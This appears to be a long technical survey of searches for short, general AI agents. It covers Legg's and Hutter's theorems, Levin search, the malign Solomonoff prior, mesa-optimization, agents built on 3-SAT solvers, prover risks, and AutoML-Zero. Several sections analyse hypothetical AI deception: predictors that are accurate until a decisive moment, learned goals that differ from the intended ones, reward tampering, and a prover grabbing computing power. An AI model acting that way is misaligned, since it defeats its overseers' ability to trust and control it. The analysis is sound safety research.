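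The predictor is extremely slow. After 50 bits it must perform about 5 × 10^30 steps, which would take about 160,000 years on a machine that performs 10^18 steps per second. But Legg's theorem is about a predictor's length, not its speed, and the length of this predictor never grows.

AIXI-tl avoids the theorem in the same way. A program can produce a sequence that defeats AIXI-tl by running AIXI-tl and doing the opposite, but this takes up to t · 2^l steps per bit. AIXI-tl is guaranteed to match only rivals that need at most t steps per cycle, and none of them can run AIXI-tl within that limit. The time limit therefore excludes the sequences that would otherwise require the agent's program to be long.

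Legg points out that his theorem also holds for measures of complexity that include computing time. This version matters more for an agent that is both short and fast, because the agent will always fail to predict some sequence that is almost as short and fast to generate. A participant in *Computation complexity of AGI design* mentions a less contrived example, encryption. A good cipher and its key form a short, fast program that produces a stream of bits nobody expects any efficient AI to predict. Legg's theorem limits how universal a short agent can be, but an agent doesn't have to be universal to be dangerous. People can't predict the stream either, and they can still do a lot of harm.

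#### A limit on searching by proof

Legg also proves that, for any consistent formal system of mathematics, there is a value of n beyond which nobody can prove within the system that any particular predictor belongs to P_n. He estimates that this value is on the order of 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of system and machine.

His proof itself uses a list-and-test program. This short program goes through all proofs until it finds one showing that some predictor belongs to P_n, and then prints that predictor. It needs only a description of the formal system and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write. If it found such a proof, its output would therefore have a short description, but the first theorem requires every member of P_n to be complex. For large n this is a contradiction, so the program never finds a proof.

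Legg concludes that we cannot use mathematics to discover extremely powerful predictors or reinforcement learners, and that their development must at some point become mainly experimental. The theorem supports a narrower conclusion, because somebody could still write such a program without being able to prove how powerful it is. It also remains possible to prove something more modest, such as good performance on sequences that are quick to compute.

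### Levin search and Hutter's fastest algorithm

A plain list-and-test search needs a time limit set in advance. If the limit is too low, the search misses the right program, and if it's too high, the search wastes most of its time on bad ones. Levin search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973, avoids the need for a preset limit by running all programs in parallel and giving a program of ℓ bits a share of 2^−ℓ of the computer's time. A 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 of the time. Whenever a program finishes, the search checks its answer and stops at the first correct one.

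If some program of ℓ bits solves the problem in T steps, including the check, Levin search takes at most 2^ℓ · T steps. The following limits apply when the program would need one second on its own:

| Length of the program | Levin search takes at most |
|---|---|
| 10 bits | 17 minutes |
| 20 bits | 12 days |
| 40 bits | 35,000 years |
| 100 bits | 4 × 10^22 years |

The base-2 logarithm of 2^ℓ · T is ℓ + log₂ T, which is the Levin complexity. Levin complexity therefore measures, on a logarithmic scale, how long a blind but systematic search would take.

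*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* describes how Hutter removed the factor 2^ℓ from the part of the running time that grows with the problem. He did this, as *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) explains, by searching through proofs instead of programs. The user supplies a slow program, or any other exact specification of the answer. Three processes then run at once:

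- **Process A** gets 10 percent of the computing time. It goes through all proofs and collects those showing that some program always gives the specified answer and never exceeds a certain time bound.
- **Process B** gets another 10 percent. It works out what each of these time bounds comes to for the problem at hand.
- **Process C** gets the remaining 80 percent. It runs the program with the lowest known bound for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, switching whenever B finds a better one, until a program finishes.

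For an input x and any program p that A could find, the total time is at most

$$5\, t_p(x) + d_p \cdot s_p(x) + c_p,$$

where t_p(x) is the proven time bound of p, s_p(x) is the time needed to calculate that bound, and d_p and c_p are constants that do not depend on x. For large enough problems, the method is often only about five times slower than the fastest program with a proof.

Hutter calls the constants "tremendous". The constant c_p comes from a proof search like AIXI-tl's, which is infeasible even for proofs of 1,000 bits. If p and its time bound total 100 bits, d_p is about 5 × 10^31. Hutter hoped that better theorem provers would reduce the constants. He also speculated that special kinds of proof that are exponentially faster to check might reduce the constants to their logarithms. This is hard to reconcile with his formula, since most of c_p comes from the number of possible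 proofs rather than the time needed to check each one.

A second theorem in the paper bears more directly on short agents. Hutter shows that a single program can be nearly as short as the shortest provably correct one and also, apart from the factor of 5 and the constants, the fastest. To build it, one gives his algorithm the shortest provably correct program, however slow, as the specification, which adds only a fixed number of bits. A short program therefore does not have to be slow in the long run, but one built this way starts with a delay longer than any agent could wait.

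The method also requires an exact specification, such as "choose the action that AIXI would choose if it considered only environment programs within certain limits." "Be intelligent" is too vague. Given the exact specification, Hutter's algorithm would eventually find any much faster program that provably makes the same choice every time. It would ignore a program that was only about as good, which is the kind people worry about.

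### Kosoy's argument that the search is intractable

Vanessa Kosoy, writing as Squark, opened *Computation complexity of AGI design* by arguing that finding a general agent from scratch may be practically impossible. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can handle an unusually wide range of problems. Kosoy treats designing it as the optimization problem of finding a program that scores as high as possible on a mathematical measure of intelligence. She conjectures that the difficulty grows exponentially with the program's length, and that good programs have high Levin complexity.

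Kosoy's evidence is mostly analogies. A general agent could be given any other problem to solve, and mathematics often rules out algorithms that are "too good to be true". Solomonoff induction becomes computable if one limits the running time of its programs, but the computation then takes exponential time. An NP oracle, a hypothetical device that solves hard search problems, would remove much of this computation. Humans presumably have no such device, so Kosoy accepts that an agent of human ability can run efficiently, but she thinks finding one is hard.

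This is consistent with the list-and-test argument, although the two seem to conflict. If a short program can find an N-bit agent by testing 2^N candidates, the agent's Kolmogorov complexity is low. But the logarithm of the program's running time is at least N, so the search does not lower the agent's Levin complexity. A critic in the thread thought one could cheat by returning the unfinished search as the agent and letting it finish after being switched on. Kosoy replied that her measure accounts for limited resources, so an agent with such a long start-up time would not count as intelligent.

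#### How evolution could have managed it

Evolution also had limited resources, yet it produced human intelligence. Kosoy attributes this to luck and a selection effect. The chance of intelligence evolving on any one planet was tiny, but an infinite universe has enough planets for it to happen somewhere, and only those planets have anyone who can ask why it happened.

She divides human intelligence into an easy module, which natural selection can improve step by step, and a hard module, which contains most of the complexity. An ancestor had an early version of the easy module and a crude substitute for the hard one. The real hard module then appeared by luck, and selection quickly adapted the easy module to it. If the hard module needed just 300 particular bits to appear at once, the chance of that in a single random trial would be about 1 in 10^90.

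A lucky step can happen at any point in the time available, so it would be suspicious if this one had come immediately after evolution had everything else ready. Kosoy considers hands the best candidate for the last thing evolution had to prepare. Hands evolved about 100 million years ago, and Earth will have trees for roughly another 600 million years, so she thinks the gap between hands and the lucky step was long enough to be consistent with luck.

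If Kosoy is right, nobody will design a general agent from scratch in the near future. People would have to copy the hard module from the brain and improve the easy one. She expected that this would take a large government project and feared that an authoritarian government would be the first to try.

#### Objections

Several participants objected that computer scientists routinely find good approximate solutions to problems that are intractable in the worst case, such as finding the shortest route through hundreds of cities. Kosoy and others replied that approximation can, under widely believed assumptions, be provably hard too, and that there is a theory of hardness for average cases. But Kosoy admitted that her argument involved "handwaving" and that human-level AI might be feasible even if the difficulty grows exponentially.

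The account of evolution drew more criticism. Dolphins, octopuses and some birds are fairly intelligent although they are not closely related to us, so intelligence probably didn't depend on a unique stroke of luck. Kosoy said she was more sure that a hard step existed than where it was. After reading a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom on evolution and selection effects, she called her own treatment "unforgivably oversimplified".

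Another participant pointed out that computers had already beaten people at chess but could not see or move as well as a wolf, so the evolutionarily older abilities seemed to be the hard ones. One example in that discussion of what AI could not yet do reliably was distinguishing cats from dogs in photographs, and Kosoy listed proving mathematical theorems among the creative tasks at which it failed. Training with a practical amount of computation has since produced networks that do both, which is evidence against the idea that finding capable programs is intractable in general.

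The evidence is weaker against Kosoy's exact claim about Levin complexity. A training run of 10^26 operations adds only about 86 bits to the Levin complexity of the finished network. The code and the data can add far more, since people have already put a lot of work into what they write. Training starts from this work, whereas Kosoy was asking what one could find without it. High complexity makes a particular thing hard to obtain from nothing. But as her critics noted, it's easy to obtain something of high complexity, for example by tossing a coin a million times.

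### Does intelligence have a simple algorithm?

Genetics gives a rough idea of how much information evolution had to find. In the appendix to his online textbook, *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Michael Nielsen notes that the human and chimpanzee genomes differ at about 125 million positions. Each position takes 2 bits to describe, so the difference comes to 250 million bits. Nielsen assumes for the sake of argument that half of this concerns the brain, which leaves 125 million bits, or about 30 times the information in the King James Bible.

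That is more than 5,000 times as many bits as in a page of code, but far too few to describe the brain's connections individually. Nielsen estimates that even a coarse description of all of them would take 70 quadrillion bits. Genes must therefore specify only a general plan, and growth and experience supply the rest.

The estimate could be much too high or much too low. Most of the 125 million bits may be unimportant details, but human intelligence may also depend mainly on what we share with chimpanzees, which the calculation leaves out. Nielsen guesses that the most interesting principles are in the genetic differences between the two species. A genome also needs a living cell to read it, much as a short program needs an interpreter.

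An experiment on ferrets gives some support to the idea of a common principle. Researchers led by Mriganka Sur rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally processes sound. That region developed a disorderly version of the structures found in the visual cortex, and the ferrets learned to respond differently to lights from different directions. Nielsen cautions that the tests measured only very crude vision.

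The evidence against a simple algorithm for intelligence includes behavior common to all human cultures and the many brain regions with specialized functions. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky concluded that intelligence comes from many different mechanisms, not from a single principle. Nielsen isn't convinced, because different structures can arise from the same rules, just as a single law of gravity explains the motions of comets and planets.

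Nielsen recommends that researchers act as though a simple algorithm exists, since optimists are more likely to discover something. But he doesn't believe anyone will ever find a program of a thousand lines or fewer that implements AI. At 40 characters a line, a thousand lines come to 320,000 bits, which is 13 times the page of code that people have in mind when they call AIXI-tl simple. This is Nielsen's judgment, not something he has proved, and it doesn't rule out a program of a hundred thousand lines, which would be far too long for blind search but well within reach of ordinary programmers.

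### Agents nobody asked for

The searches described so far are meant to find an intelligent agent, but a search for something that sounds harmless, such as a good predictor, might also find one. In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that this could happen in Solomonoff induction. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) explains how. Some very short programs simulate a whole universe with simple laws. If intelligent beings evolve in that universe and gradually take control of it, they may also control the part that the program reads out as its prediction. They could then predict our observations correctly until a false prediction would influence an important decision, and make the false prediction then.

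Solomonoff induction gives more weight to shorter programs, so the beings' program outweighs an honest one only if it is shorter. Suppose an honest program takes 700 bits to describe our universe and 400 to locate the camera whose images it has to predict. The beings' program takes 800 bits to describe their universe and 250 to locate their output. It is 50 bits shorter, so it gets about 10^15 times as much weight. Its first false prediction would eliminate it, but only after somebody had acted on that prediction.

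Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) gives a reason why the beings' program might be shorter. Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that it is running on a computer in the world it predicts. It allows for the possibility that its data comes from inside a star, so an honest program needs bits to specify a robot's camera as the source. Beings who want to influence decisions would consider only places where someone makes decisions, so their program needs fewer of those bits. *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, which defends Christiano's argument, illustrates the idea with us as the beings. In its scenario, our civilization lasts for a very long time, spreads through the universe and discovers that its laws of physics are extremely simple in a certain model of computation.

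#### Doubts about the simulated beings

nostalgebraist's *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that the beings could not work out what to do. They live in a computable universe, so they can't calculate Solomonoff's weights or simulate anyone who does. They could simulate people who use a practical substitute, but practical people prefer fast programs, and a program that has to simulate a universe full of irrelevant galaxies is very slow. If the beings tried to simulate a world that was in turn simulating them, they would never catch up with their own present.

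A defender replied that influencing a process doesn't require simulating it in full. An expert on a government panel can guess how officials will choose whom to trust without simulating the whole government. The defender agreed that a predictor that made the best possible use of its computing time should not have this problem, but real predictors don't use theirs that well, so they may contain programs more efficient than they are.

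Wyeth lists further obstacles. The other universe has to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have a lot of computing power, and its inhabitants have to care about influencing universes they can never visit. Their program also loses weight whenever it predicts interference at an important moment and none occurs. Wyeth considers the argument logically possible but guesses that the problem would not arise in practice. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, David Matolcsi argues that a more general version of the argument works without Solomonoff induction.

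#### Time limits and goal-directed predictors

The discussion under Wyeth's post is more relevant to computable agents. One participant suggested a predictor that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time. Its total errors would exceed those of any efficient program in the set by at most roughly that program's length in bits. Another replied that a time limit would exclude any full simulation of our universe, which takes too much computation. The search would be left with programs that predict efficiently by other means, and some of these might have goals of their own. Such a program could predict accurately for years, then make a false prediction when doing so would best serve its goals.

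The limit on errors offers little protection against this. If a predictor gives the true outcome a probability of 1 percent, it loses log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. A limit of 1,000 bits therefore allows about 150 such errors, and it doesn't prevent them from coming at the worst possible time.

AIXI-tl works differently because it only uses programs proven never to overstate their expected reward. A program that would sacrifice reward for its own goal could not validly count that reward in its estimate. But it could pursue that goal wherever doing so did not reduce its reward. The expected reward is an average over environment programs weighted by length, so if Christiano is right about those weights, the simulated beings could distort the standard AIXI-tl applies to every program.

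#### The same problem in trained networks

A search can return an agent nobody asked for even if it doesn't consider simulated universes. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) describes how ordinary training might do this. The paper calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score highly on some objective. Training is an optimizer that searches through possible networks. If the network it finds is also an optimizer, the paper calls that network a mesa-optimizer. Its objective is whatever happened to produce good results in training, which may not be what the programmers specified.

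In the paper's example, an agent learns to find the doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to look for doors or to look for red things, and its results in these mazes can't show which. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that looks for red things will skillfully find those objects instead of the doors. A search that lists and tests programs has the same weakness because it judges them only by their answers. A program whose goal is to answer well will get the same score as one that answers well only to pass the test.

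Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected organisms for spreading their genes and produced humans, who sometimes decide not to have children. They use the analogy mainly to show that this can happen, and don't expect it to survive close scrutiny. Most systems that do their job well are not optimizers. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do it, and a network may rely on many learned rules instead of searching. Hubinger and colleagues write that the conditions under which training produces mesa-optimizers are "very poorly understood". They also assume that a system with an internal search will pursue a coherent objective, which may not be true.

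Some critics see no special danger here. They think that which goal a network has learned is an ordinary question about how it generalizes, which researchers can study by experiment. Networks do tend to learn simple functions, but "simple" means something like "changing smoothly with the input", and the critics see no reason why this tendency should favor programs that deceive their makers.

Whether a preference for fast programs would help is an open question. It would strongly penalize simulated universes, which are slow to run. But a compact internal search can be a fast way to handle many situations, so the same preference might favor a goal-directed program over a long list of rules.

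## Using a mathematical problem solver to find or run an agent

AIXI-tl spends nearly all its time on two searches, one through proofs and one through programs. Hutter suggested replacing them with heuristic search, genetic algorithms and advanced theorem provers. But he wrote that removing the factor 2^l without losing universality would "probably" be very difficult, and by 2003 he had changed "probably" to "almost certainly". He also conceded that he had only moved the AI problem to a different level.

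Both searches are for something hard to find but easy to recognize. A machine that solved all such problems quickly would therefore make AIXI-tl much more practical. Members of the forum LessWrong once discussed what they would do with such a machine.

### P, NP and 3-SAT

A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions on variables that can each be true or false. Each condition joins at most three variables, or their opposites, with "or", and the task is to find values that satisfy all the conditions. For example, the conditions "x or y or z", "not x or not y" and "not z" are all satisfied if x is true and the other two are false. With 300 variables there are 2^300 combinations, but a computer can check a proposed one in moments.

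In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Scott Aaronson explains that complexity theorists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n². P is the class of problems that an efficient algorithm can solve. NP is the class of problems for which an efficient algorithm can check a proposed solution. 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that every problem in NP has an efficient translation into 3-SAT. An efficient algorithm for 3-SAT would therefore solve all of them and prove that P = NP. Aaronson compares P = NP to a world in which anyone able to appreciate a great symphony could also compose one. He writes that essentially all complexity theorists assume P ≠ NP.

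In *What would you do with a solution to 3-SAT?*, some participants planned to make money with such a solver or settle famous conjectures. One argued that it would make an unfriendly AI comparatively easy to build, because an agent could use the solver as a component and give it two kinds of query:

- A learning query asks for a model of at most N bits that reproduces the agent's sensory data, to within some error, in at most K steps.
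- A planning query asks for actions that, according to this model, will lead to outcome A within S steps, with at least a given probability.

### Learning with a solver

The learning query belongs to NP because anyone can check a proposed model by running it for K steps and comparing its output with the data. A solver that only answers yes or no is enough to find the shortest model. The agent first narrows down N until it knows that model's length. It then asks whether some model of that length starts with a 1, fixes that bit, and moves on to the next. If the shortest model is 24,000 bits long, or about a page, this takes about 24,000 questions, whereas trying models one by one could mean testing up to 2^24,000 candidates.

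Such an agent would also need much less experience than MC-AIXI. MC-AIXI's context tree needs data from about a billion contexts to learn that certain bits in a random stream copy the bit 30 places earlier. In a search for the shortest program, the rule saves one bit of description for each copied bit. If the rule takes 200 bits to write down, the shortest model will include it after little more than 200 copies. The agent could even learn to predict the encrypted stream from the previous section, because the program that generates it is short and fast.

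Participants in the thread also discussed Aaronson's idea of asking for the smallest circuits (fixed networks of simple logic gates) that output the history of the stock market, the human genome or the works of Shakespeare. One participant doubted that a circuit fitted so closely to past data would be useful. Another replied that the smallest circuit would not be overfitted. Given 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21 and a hundred more numbers of the same series, it would calculate them by the Fibonacci rule instead of storing them.

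Nobody knows whether the stock market has such a rule. But any regularity in the data shortens the description, so the smallest circuit would use it, and people could then use it for prediction. The rest of the circuit would store noise, which is why the learning query allows some error. One participant added that historical regularities would disappear if several traders had solvers at once.

Researchers are still studying how hard it is to find hidden patterns in apparently random data. Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) describes how researchers found this question to be closely connected to why it is so difficult to prove that any problem is hard.

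### Planning with a solver

If the model is deterministic, the planning query is also in NP, because one can check a proposed list of actions by running the model. Computing the exact expected reward is harder for two reasons.

One difficulty is that calculating a plan's expected reward requires counting. Suppose the model uses 100 random bits, so each plan has 2^100 possible futures. An NP oracle can determine whether at least one of them leads to outcome A, but the expected reward depends on how many do. Complexity theorists believe that counting solutions is harder than finding one.

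A good plan depends on what the agent sees along the way. Even with just one yes-or-no observation per cycle, a full plan for 100 cycles has to cover about 2^100 situations. Such a plan would be too long to write down, so nobody could check it.

Approximation avoids most of this difficulty. The agent can consider only short programs that choose actions, rather than full plans, and evaluate them on a fixed random sample of futures rather than all of them. The solver then searches for a program that earns at least a certain average reward over the sample, which is again easy to check. The sample has to be large enough to make it unlikely that any program scores well by luck. For programs of up to 1,000 bits, about 3.5 million futures are enough to estimate every program's expected reward to within 1 percent of the maximum, with less than a one-in-a-million chance of failure.

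Sampling would miss a future that occurs one time in a billion, even if that future mattered a great deal. Known methods can estimate even such a tiny probability to within a chosen percentage, using an NP oracle and random bits.

### AIXI-tl with a solver

AIXI-tl needs no approximation of this kind, because its competing programs supply their own claims and proofs. Nobody in the thread works this out, but a solver could make exactly the choice AIXI-tl makes. In each cycle, the agent would ask the solver whether there is a program of at most l bits, with a proof of validity of at most l_P bits, that claims a reward of at least w when run on the history so far for t steps per cycle. Checking an answer means verifying the proof and running one program. The agent would raise or lower w until it found the highest valid claim, then take the action from that program's output. This would remove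 both exponential factors, 2^l and 2^(l_P).

Whether the result would be fast enough to use depends on the solver. Suppose that t is a billion steps, l_P is 1,000 bits and the machine performs 10^18 steps per second. In the first cycle, the check takes about 10^9 steps, and by the thousandth cycle it takes about 10^12, because the program has to run through the whole history. The translated 3-SAT problem is at least roughly as large as the number of steps in the check. Ignoring constant factors, one question would take:

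| Solver's running time for size n | First cycle | Thousandth cycle |
|---|---|---|
| n | a billionth of a second | a millionth of a second |
| n² | 1 second | 12 days |
| n³ | 32 years | 32 billion years |

All three solvers run in polynomial time, but only the fastest would make a practical agent at these limits. Each action would also require asking the solver a few dozen questions.

A proof that P = NP would not necessarily provide a usable solver. If P = NP, Levin search, which gives shorter programs a larger share of computing time, already solves every solvable 3-SAT problem in polynomial time. Its running time includes a factor of 2^ℓ, where ℓ is the length in bits of the unknown fast program. This factor is constant, but for a 1,000-bit program it would be about 10^301, which makes the search impractical. For the worry about a short, fast agent to apply, somebody would have to find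 the fast program itself. If that program were also short, adding it to AIXI-tl's code would produce an agent that was general, short and possibly fast.

### Telling the solver what to want

A critic in the thread objected that a solver answers only precisely defined questions, so its owner would still have to define the outcome A. The participant who had proposed the queries replied that A could be any property of the outcome the owner cared about, such as the number of paperclips.

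This reply works well for a reward, which is already one of the numbers in the sensory data, but not for paperclips, which are as hard to identify in an arbitrary model as the parcels were. The easiest agent to build with a solver is therefore a reward maximizer, which would have the same reason as AIXI to tamper with its reward.

Several participants agreed that a solver would help much more with making an AI capable than with making it friendly. One proposed using it to search for short phrases that a digital copy of a human mind would classify as insights into how to make an AI friendly. Another feared that many of these phrases would manipulate the reader instead. The proposer's precautions included a strict limit on length, a team of reviewers, and printing the best 100,000 phrases in random order rather than only the best one. He argued that this was no riskier than people thinking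 about the problem themselves, since their own ideas could also mislead them.

### Has anyone found a fast solver?

P versus NP was still open at the end of November 2026, although AI systems had produced several claims close to it. On October 26, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which assumes that any algorithm for 3-SAT takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, the model's algorithm counts the solutions exactly in subexponential time. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) reports that Anthropic published its own disproof hours later.

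Computing exact expected reward requires counting solutions, so the claim bears on both difficulties of running an agent with a solver, which are finding solutions and counting them. But a subexponential algorithm can still be far too slow. For example, a hypothetical algorithm that took 2^(n/log₂ n) steps would need about 2^50,000 steps for a problem with a million variables. Anthropic's paper states that its result has no bearing on solving formulas in practice.

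OpenAI's proof passed a check in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step of a proof. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean means the same as the claim in the paper. Two of the researchers who proposed the hypothesis, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, are examining the proof with Ryan Williams of MIT. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* quotes them as saying that nobody should take their participation as certification.

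Other claims point toward P ≠ NP. On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI separately published proofs of Valiant's 1979 conjecture, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The conjecture is that some easily defined formulas cannot be calculated efficiently with additions and multiplications. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic's notice that no human mathematician had checked its proof. After these and related claims, Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

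*Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* (Allender and Williams, 2025) rejects a published proof that P ≠ NP because the proof makes an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms, which is a reason for caution about such claims. Even a correct proof would rule out only a solver that is efficient on every problem. A solver might still be fast on the particular problems that an agent's queries produce, much as Kosoy's argument that finding an agent is intractable leaves room for easier special cases.

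### Could a theorem prover be dangerous?

Existing theorem provers are the closest real systems to the imagined solver. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, which Aaronson describes, the logician Kurt Gödel asked how quickly a machine could decide whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. He wrote that if the time grew only like n or n², a machine could replace the mathematician's mental effort on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms. This problem is now known to be NP-complete.

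In another forum discussion, a user asked how an AI could be dangerous if people trained it only to prove formal statements. Most of the answers concerned what people might do with its proofs. They could break encryption, or ask about unsolved problems in physics and use the answers to build superweapons. They might also come to trust a prover enough to rely on proofs nobody had checked, until something important failed. One participant suggested accepting only proofs simple enough to verify. Another doubted that people would keep to this limit if more complicated proofs were useful, and pointed out that even simple proofs could become too numerous to check.

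The prover itself would cause harm only under further assumptions. A prover that exploited a bug in its proof checker would fail at its task, but the user did not think this would endanger anyone. The user was more concerned about a prover that learned about the outside world and chose its outputs to get more computing power or easier questions. In an extreme case, it might try to take over the world's computers to finish a very long proof. One participant thought the risk depends on how people make the prover, because training might produce a system whose preferences about theorems extend to the real world, while a program that simply met the specification would be much less dangerous.

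This distinction is sound, and it favors the imagined 3-SAT solver over the real systems. A solver that only manipulates variables has no goals of its own until somebody makes it part of an agent. The user also hoped that a prover trained only on mathematics would know nothing about people, but the most successful provers of 2026 were probably not trained only on mathematics. Anthropic credits its proof of Valiant's conjecture to a research version of Claude, its general-purpose AI, which presumably learned from a lot of ordinary text.

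### What would one have to ask to get an agent?

To get an agent from a prover, one would need a formal statement whose proof contains the agent. The statement could be that some program of at most N bits takes at most t steps per cycle and earns an average reward of at least v in a set of environments E. A constructive proof of this would have to supply the program.

The result then depends on E. If E contains only small grid worlds, the result will be an agent for small grid worlds. If E contains all computable environments, the ranking of agents again depends on the choice of universal machine. If E is meant to be the real world, nobody has a formal description of it to put into the statement. Hutter points out that unlimited computing power would make optimal chess trivial but not driving a car, because even defining the driving problem precisely is a challenge. This is why he proposed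 AIXI as a definition of the AI problem.

Using recorded data avoids the need to describe the world. One can again use the learning query, asking for a program of at most N bits that compresses a large collection of text or video to less than a certain size within K steps. The answer would be a predictor, which still needs planning and a goal to become an agent. But the query is precise, and checking the answer takes only one run.

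Hutter raises a more speculative obstacle, though he offers no evidence for it. Evolution may have stored information in our genes that no efficient algorithm can recover from a simple definition of intelligence. He compares this information to the number Ω, whose first n binary digits contain the answers to 2^n undecidable problems. A program can approximate Ω from below, but the time it needs to get the first n digits right grows faster than any computable function of n, so a fast 3-SAT solver would not help. If intelligence depends on such information, a prover starting from a formal definition would never find an efficient agent.

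### What AI mathematics could do by late 2026

Some of the AI results of 2026 are well established. In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a question about polynomial formulas that dates back to 1884. He credited Anthropic's model Fable. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026), several independent mathematicians have verified the counterexample. Although it was hard to find, it is easy to check because it consists of three short polynomials.

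The largest release, which is harder to judge, came on October 6, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They fall into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. Most results came from a fixed procedure that used, on average, about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

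OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports. By the end of November, about 42 percent of the main results had a formal proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the papers to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the results that had no formal proof.

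In 2025, an OpenAI manager announced, before anyone had examined the results, that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had only found existing solutions that the keeper of the list did not know about. Many of the 2026 manuscripts, by contrast, come with proofs that a computer has checked, but a formal check does not show that a result is new or important.

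None of the accounts of these results describes an agent algorithm, but a result about learning or planning could have gone unnoticed among the 722 manuscripts, which cover subjects such as algebra, geometry, number theory, logic and theoretical computer science. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture among the unconfirmed results. Of the claimed results, this is the one most obviously relevant to the difficulty of search. If the conjecture is true, then for many optimization problems even a good approximation is as hard to find as the solution of an NP-complete problem.

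Later claims are more relevant to the speed of agents that people can already build. Root.cz reports that on November 24 OpenAI published a method for multiplying two n × n tables of numbers in about n^2.25 steps, together with a proof that no method of the same kind can do better for large tables. Such multiplications take up most of a neural network's running time, and the schoolbook method needs about n³ steps. For n = 10,000, the new method would be about a thousand times faster if constant factors did not matter, but they often matter a great deal in methods of this kind.

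So far, the model's known successes have been answers to precise questions, and "find a better agent" is not precise. But people may not always have to supply the precise question. Some mathematicians suspected that the model itself had posed certain problems in the October release, because they seemed too specific, or too contrary to what experts believed, for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of them. OpenAI did not answer *Scientific American*'s question about this, according to Infobae. A model that can choose good problems in number theory might also be able to find a useful formal question about agents.

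## Learning algorithms that automated search has already found

The searches that researchers have run generate programs, test them, keep those that score well, and change them slightly to get new ones. They use neither a formal definition of intelligence nor proofs. Some have found learning algorithms that work. How much that supports the worry about short, dangerous agents depends on whether the algorithms were short, whether people understood them, whether they worked outside the test, and whether they were whole agents or only parts.

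### A learning program evolved from nothing

Most early searches of this kind combined parts that experts had designed, such as neural network layers. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to do without such parts. Their programs act on a small memory and consist of three functions. "Setup" fills the memory, "Predict" reads an example and produces an answer, and "Learn" sees the correct answer and may change the memory. Each line of a program applies one of 65 operations that people typically learn by the end of high school. The researchers excluded derivatives and everything specific to machine learning.

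The search starts with a population of empty programs. In each cycle, it deletes the oldest program, picks about ten others at random, copies the best of them and changes the copy. A change can add or remove a line, fill a whole function with random lines, or alter one detail of a line.

Good programs are very rare in this space. For the simple task of fitting a linear formula to data, only about one random program in 10 million was good enough, even after the researchers restricted the operations and the number of lines to what a known solution needs. Evolution was five times as efficient as random sampling on this task. On nonlinear data, random sampling found no good programs.

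For the nonlinear tests, the researchers generated the correct answers with small neural networks called teachers. When a test used only one teacher, evolution produced a program with that teacher's weights written in as constants. The program scored well without learning anything, so it is a real example of the lookup table that an imagined search for superintelligence might return. With up to 100 teachers, no single set of constants would work for all of them, and evolution produced a program that learned the weights from examples.

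That program has 14 lines. It multiplies the input by a table of weights, sets negative results to zero and combines the rest into a prediction. It then calculates the error and works backwards through these steps to find how much to change each weight, which is backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks. The evolved version simplifies the update in the last layer by changing the weights of all active units by the same amount, however active each one was.

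Without comments and headings, the code is about 230 characters, or 1,840 bits, which is less than a tenth of a page. This count excludes the interpreter that runs the code. The researchers also helped the search a lot in this experiment by allowing only the operations that such a network uses and fixing the length of each function in advance.

They removed those restrictions for the main experiment, in which the programs had to tell apart two kinds of object in tiny photographs. The experiment used 10,000 parallel processes, and runs generally lasted five days. In 13 of 20 runs, the evolved program did better on new pairs of objects than a two-layer neural network designed by people. The best program was 84.06 percent accurate on the final test, compared with 82.22 percent for the network. It was also more accurate on three other collections of pictures, by 0.4 to 3 percentage points. These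 are small gains over a weak baseline, since the search space could not express convolution, a technique that image-recognition networks had long relied on.

#### What was in the winning program

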